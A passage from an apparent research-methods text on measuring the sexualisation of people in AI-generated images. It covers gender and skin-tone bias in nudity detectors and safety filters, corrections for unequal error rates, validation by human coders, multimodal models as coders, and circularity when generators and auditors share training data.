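| Five-category detector | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Classifier trained on CLIP's output | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
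| Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

If a generator never sexualised anyone, but the second detector made the same errors on its images as on the web photographs, a researcher using that detector would report that the generator sexualised women 28 times as often as men.

The women and men in these photographs weren't matched for clothing or pose, so differences in clothing may explain part of the gap. Leu and colleagues found other evidence of bias by covering random parts of each picture and measuring how the score changed. The second detector relied heavily on women's faces. In one picture, it responded to a woman's face even though the man beside her showed much more skin. The safety checker had different problems, including flagging doughnuts and sausages.

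All three detectors flagged people with lighter skin more often. For the second detector, the rates on web photographs were 8.4% for lighter skin and 1.9% for darker skin. If researchers used that detector to code generated images, lighter-skinned women could appear more sexualised than darker-skinned women in the same clothes. Leu and colleagues advise caution because their sample had far fewer people with darker skin.

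Not every detector flags women more often than men. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three detectors on 3,173 artistic nudes, all of which they considered safe. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, and OpenNSFW2 flagged 35.0% and 35.7%. The three detectors gave conflicting results for 1,171 of the pictures (37%), so the choice of detector could change both the overall flagging rate and the gap between women and men.

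Text filters can have similar biases. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-Guard, a safety filter for language models, flagged 19% of texts mentioning men and at least 30% of those mentioning women. If an image service screened prompts with such a filter, it might refuse more requests for images of women than of men, leaving more images of women missing from a researcher's sample.

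### Correcting unequal errors

Suppose a generator sexualises 5% of women and 5% of men. A detector has a sensitivity of .9, meaning that it flags 90% of the sexualised images. It also wrongly flags 8% of the other images of women and 2% of the other images of men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sexualised | 50 | 50 |
| Sexualised and flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Not sexualised but flagged | 76 | 19 |
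| Measured rate | 12.1% | 6.4% |

The generator treats women and men equally, but the measured rate for women is almost twice as high. Collecting more images would only make this false result look more certain.

If p is the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

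This is (.121 − .08) / (.9 − .08) = .05 for women and (.064 − .02) / (.9 − .02) = .05 for men.

The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If the researcher used the average false-positive rate of 5% for everyone, the corrected rates would be 8.4% for women and 1.6% for men, and the gap between them would be further from the true gap than the uncorrected gap is.

Humans have to code some of the images to estimate the error rates. A random sample of 300 images of women would be too small, because only about 15 would be sexualised, too few to estimate sensitivity well. The other 285 would give a false-positive rate of 8%, plus or minus about 3 points. Within that range, the corrected rate for women could be from about 1% to 8%.

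Researchers also can't safely reuse error rates from another study. The second detector in Leu and colleagues' study had a false-positive rate for women of 18.5% in one photo collection and 5.1% in the other. A different generator or art style could also change the rate.

It is more efficient to sample by the detector's decision, much as researchers enrich a reliability sample:

1. Run the detector on all the images, say 10,000 of women. At the rates above, it flags 1,210.
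2. Draw 300 of the flagged images and 300 of the unflagged ones at random.
3. Mix them and have human coders apply the codebook without seeing the flags. In this example, they would find about 112 sexualised images among the flagged and one or two among the unflagged.
4. Multiply the share of sexualised images in each sample by the number of images it represents, and add the results. Here that gives about 450 flagged and 50 unflagged images, or 5% of the 10,000.
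5. Repeat the procedure for men.

This estimates the true rate without needing s or f. The margin of error is about 1 percentage point, but that figure is approximate because so few unflagged images are sexualised. Coding 600 images at random would give a margin of about 1.7 points. The detector therefore saves work even though most of its flags are wrong.

The correction brings the detector into line with the human coders, including any bias they share.

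### Multimodal models as coders

Multimodal models suit media research better than nudity detectors in one respect, because a researcher can ask about a specific feature instead of accepting a moderation company's categories. *Beyond the Beat* (2025) used this approach on 9,799 music videos of songs from the US Billboard charts between 1980 and 2020.

The study took 20 frames from each video and asked three models (Gemini Flash, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL) six yes/no questions based on earlier manual coding schemes. Two questions were about clothing, two about poses or facial expressions, and two about movement. A video's score was the share of frames that met any of the six criteria, averaged across the models. About 10% of all frames showed a sexualised woman. The rate peaked around 2000, and dance videos scored higher than other genres.

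For validation, three people coded the same frames in 139 videos. Their average scores correlated with the models' scores at .88. This is encouraging, but it is a correlation between scores for whole videos, not agreement about individual images. If humans marked 1, 3 and 6 frames in three videos and a model marked 3, 9 and 18, the correlation would be 1, although the model marked three times as many. The model could also mark different frames from the humans and still get the same total. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over 20 frames, but they can't cancel out when coding a single generated portrait.

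Another limitation, given in a note in the study, is that the human coders counted only frames with revealing clothing. The correlation therefore doesn't validate the questions about poses, expressions or movement. It was high partly because clothing dominated the models' scores. The two clothing questions applied to 10% and 7% of frames, compared with 3% for each question about poses and expressions and 1% for each about movement.

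All six questions asked whether the image showed "one or more women" with the feature, so a man in his underwear would not be counted. The study acknowledges that it didn't assess the sexualisation of men. Researchers who want to compare women and men would have to ask the same questions about everyone. They should also avoid the wording of the second clothing question, which gives tight outfits as an example of suggestive attire, because tightness depends partly on body size.

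Moderation benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a model can apply such a codebook. *UnsafeBench* (2024) includes both real and generated images, so it can help test whether a program works equally well on each, but it sorts its 10,000 images into 11 categories of unsafe content. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) found that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified 4.1% to 36% of its generated nude and sexual images. Suggestive poses in clothed figures are probably harder to classify.

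Chakraborty and colleagues' 2026 results are more relevant because their AI coders coded images of AI-generated people. Like human coders, the AI coders agreed more on a visible detail (whether someone looked at the camera) than on a judgement (whether someone was doing a task).

A researcher using a multimodal model should give it one concrete question at a time, such as whether the midriff is bare, and allow "not visible" as an answer. The researcher can then compare the model's answers with those of human coders image by image, separately for women and men. Running the model twice can't replace this comparison, because a model that always makes the same mistake will still give consistent answers.

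### When the generator, filter and auditor share data

Automated coding becomes circular if the image checker and the image generator learned from the same material. CLIP shows how this can happen. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has NSFW tags produced with CLIP, and *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found those tags unreliable. CLIP also encoded prompts for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the safety checker in version 1.5 uses CLIP to compare the finished picture with 17 undisclosed concepts.

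Developers have continued to filter training data with NSFW classifiers. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* calculates its score from CLIP's representation of an image, and NVIDIA recommends filtering to stop generators from learning to produce unsafe material. According to Doh and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 used NSFW classifiers to filter its training data and a vision-language model to write captions.

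An audit can miss sexualised pictures if it uses the same detector as the generator's safety filter. Suppose the filter blocks 80 of a generator's 100 sexualised pictures of women. Human coders would find the other 20, but an auditor using the same detector at the same cut-off would find none, because the filter would already have blocked every picture the detector flags. A detector that misses different pictures might find most of the 20.

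Circularity can also inflate measures of sexualisation. *Multimodal datasets* describes how searches of LAION-400M for words such as "Latina" and "Desi" (South Asian) repeatedly returned NSFW images. A generator trained on such data may sexualise Latina women. A detector trained on it may learn the same association and give a higher score even to an ordinary portrait of a Latina woman, so the researcher would count the stereotype twice, once in the picture and again in the score.

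Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may have been trained on many of the same websites. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily check how independent two models are. *Beyond the Beat* acknowledges that the models behind its sexualisation score were trained partly on objectifying images.

Human coders can reveal both problems if they check unflagged images as well as flagged ones. Testing the detector on comparable photographs of real women from each group also helps reveal exaggeration.
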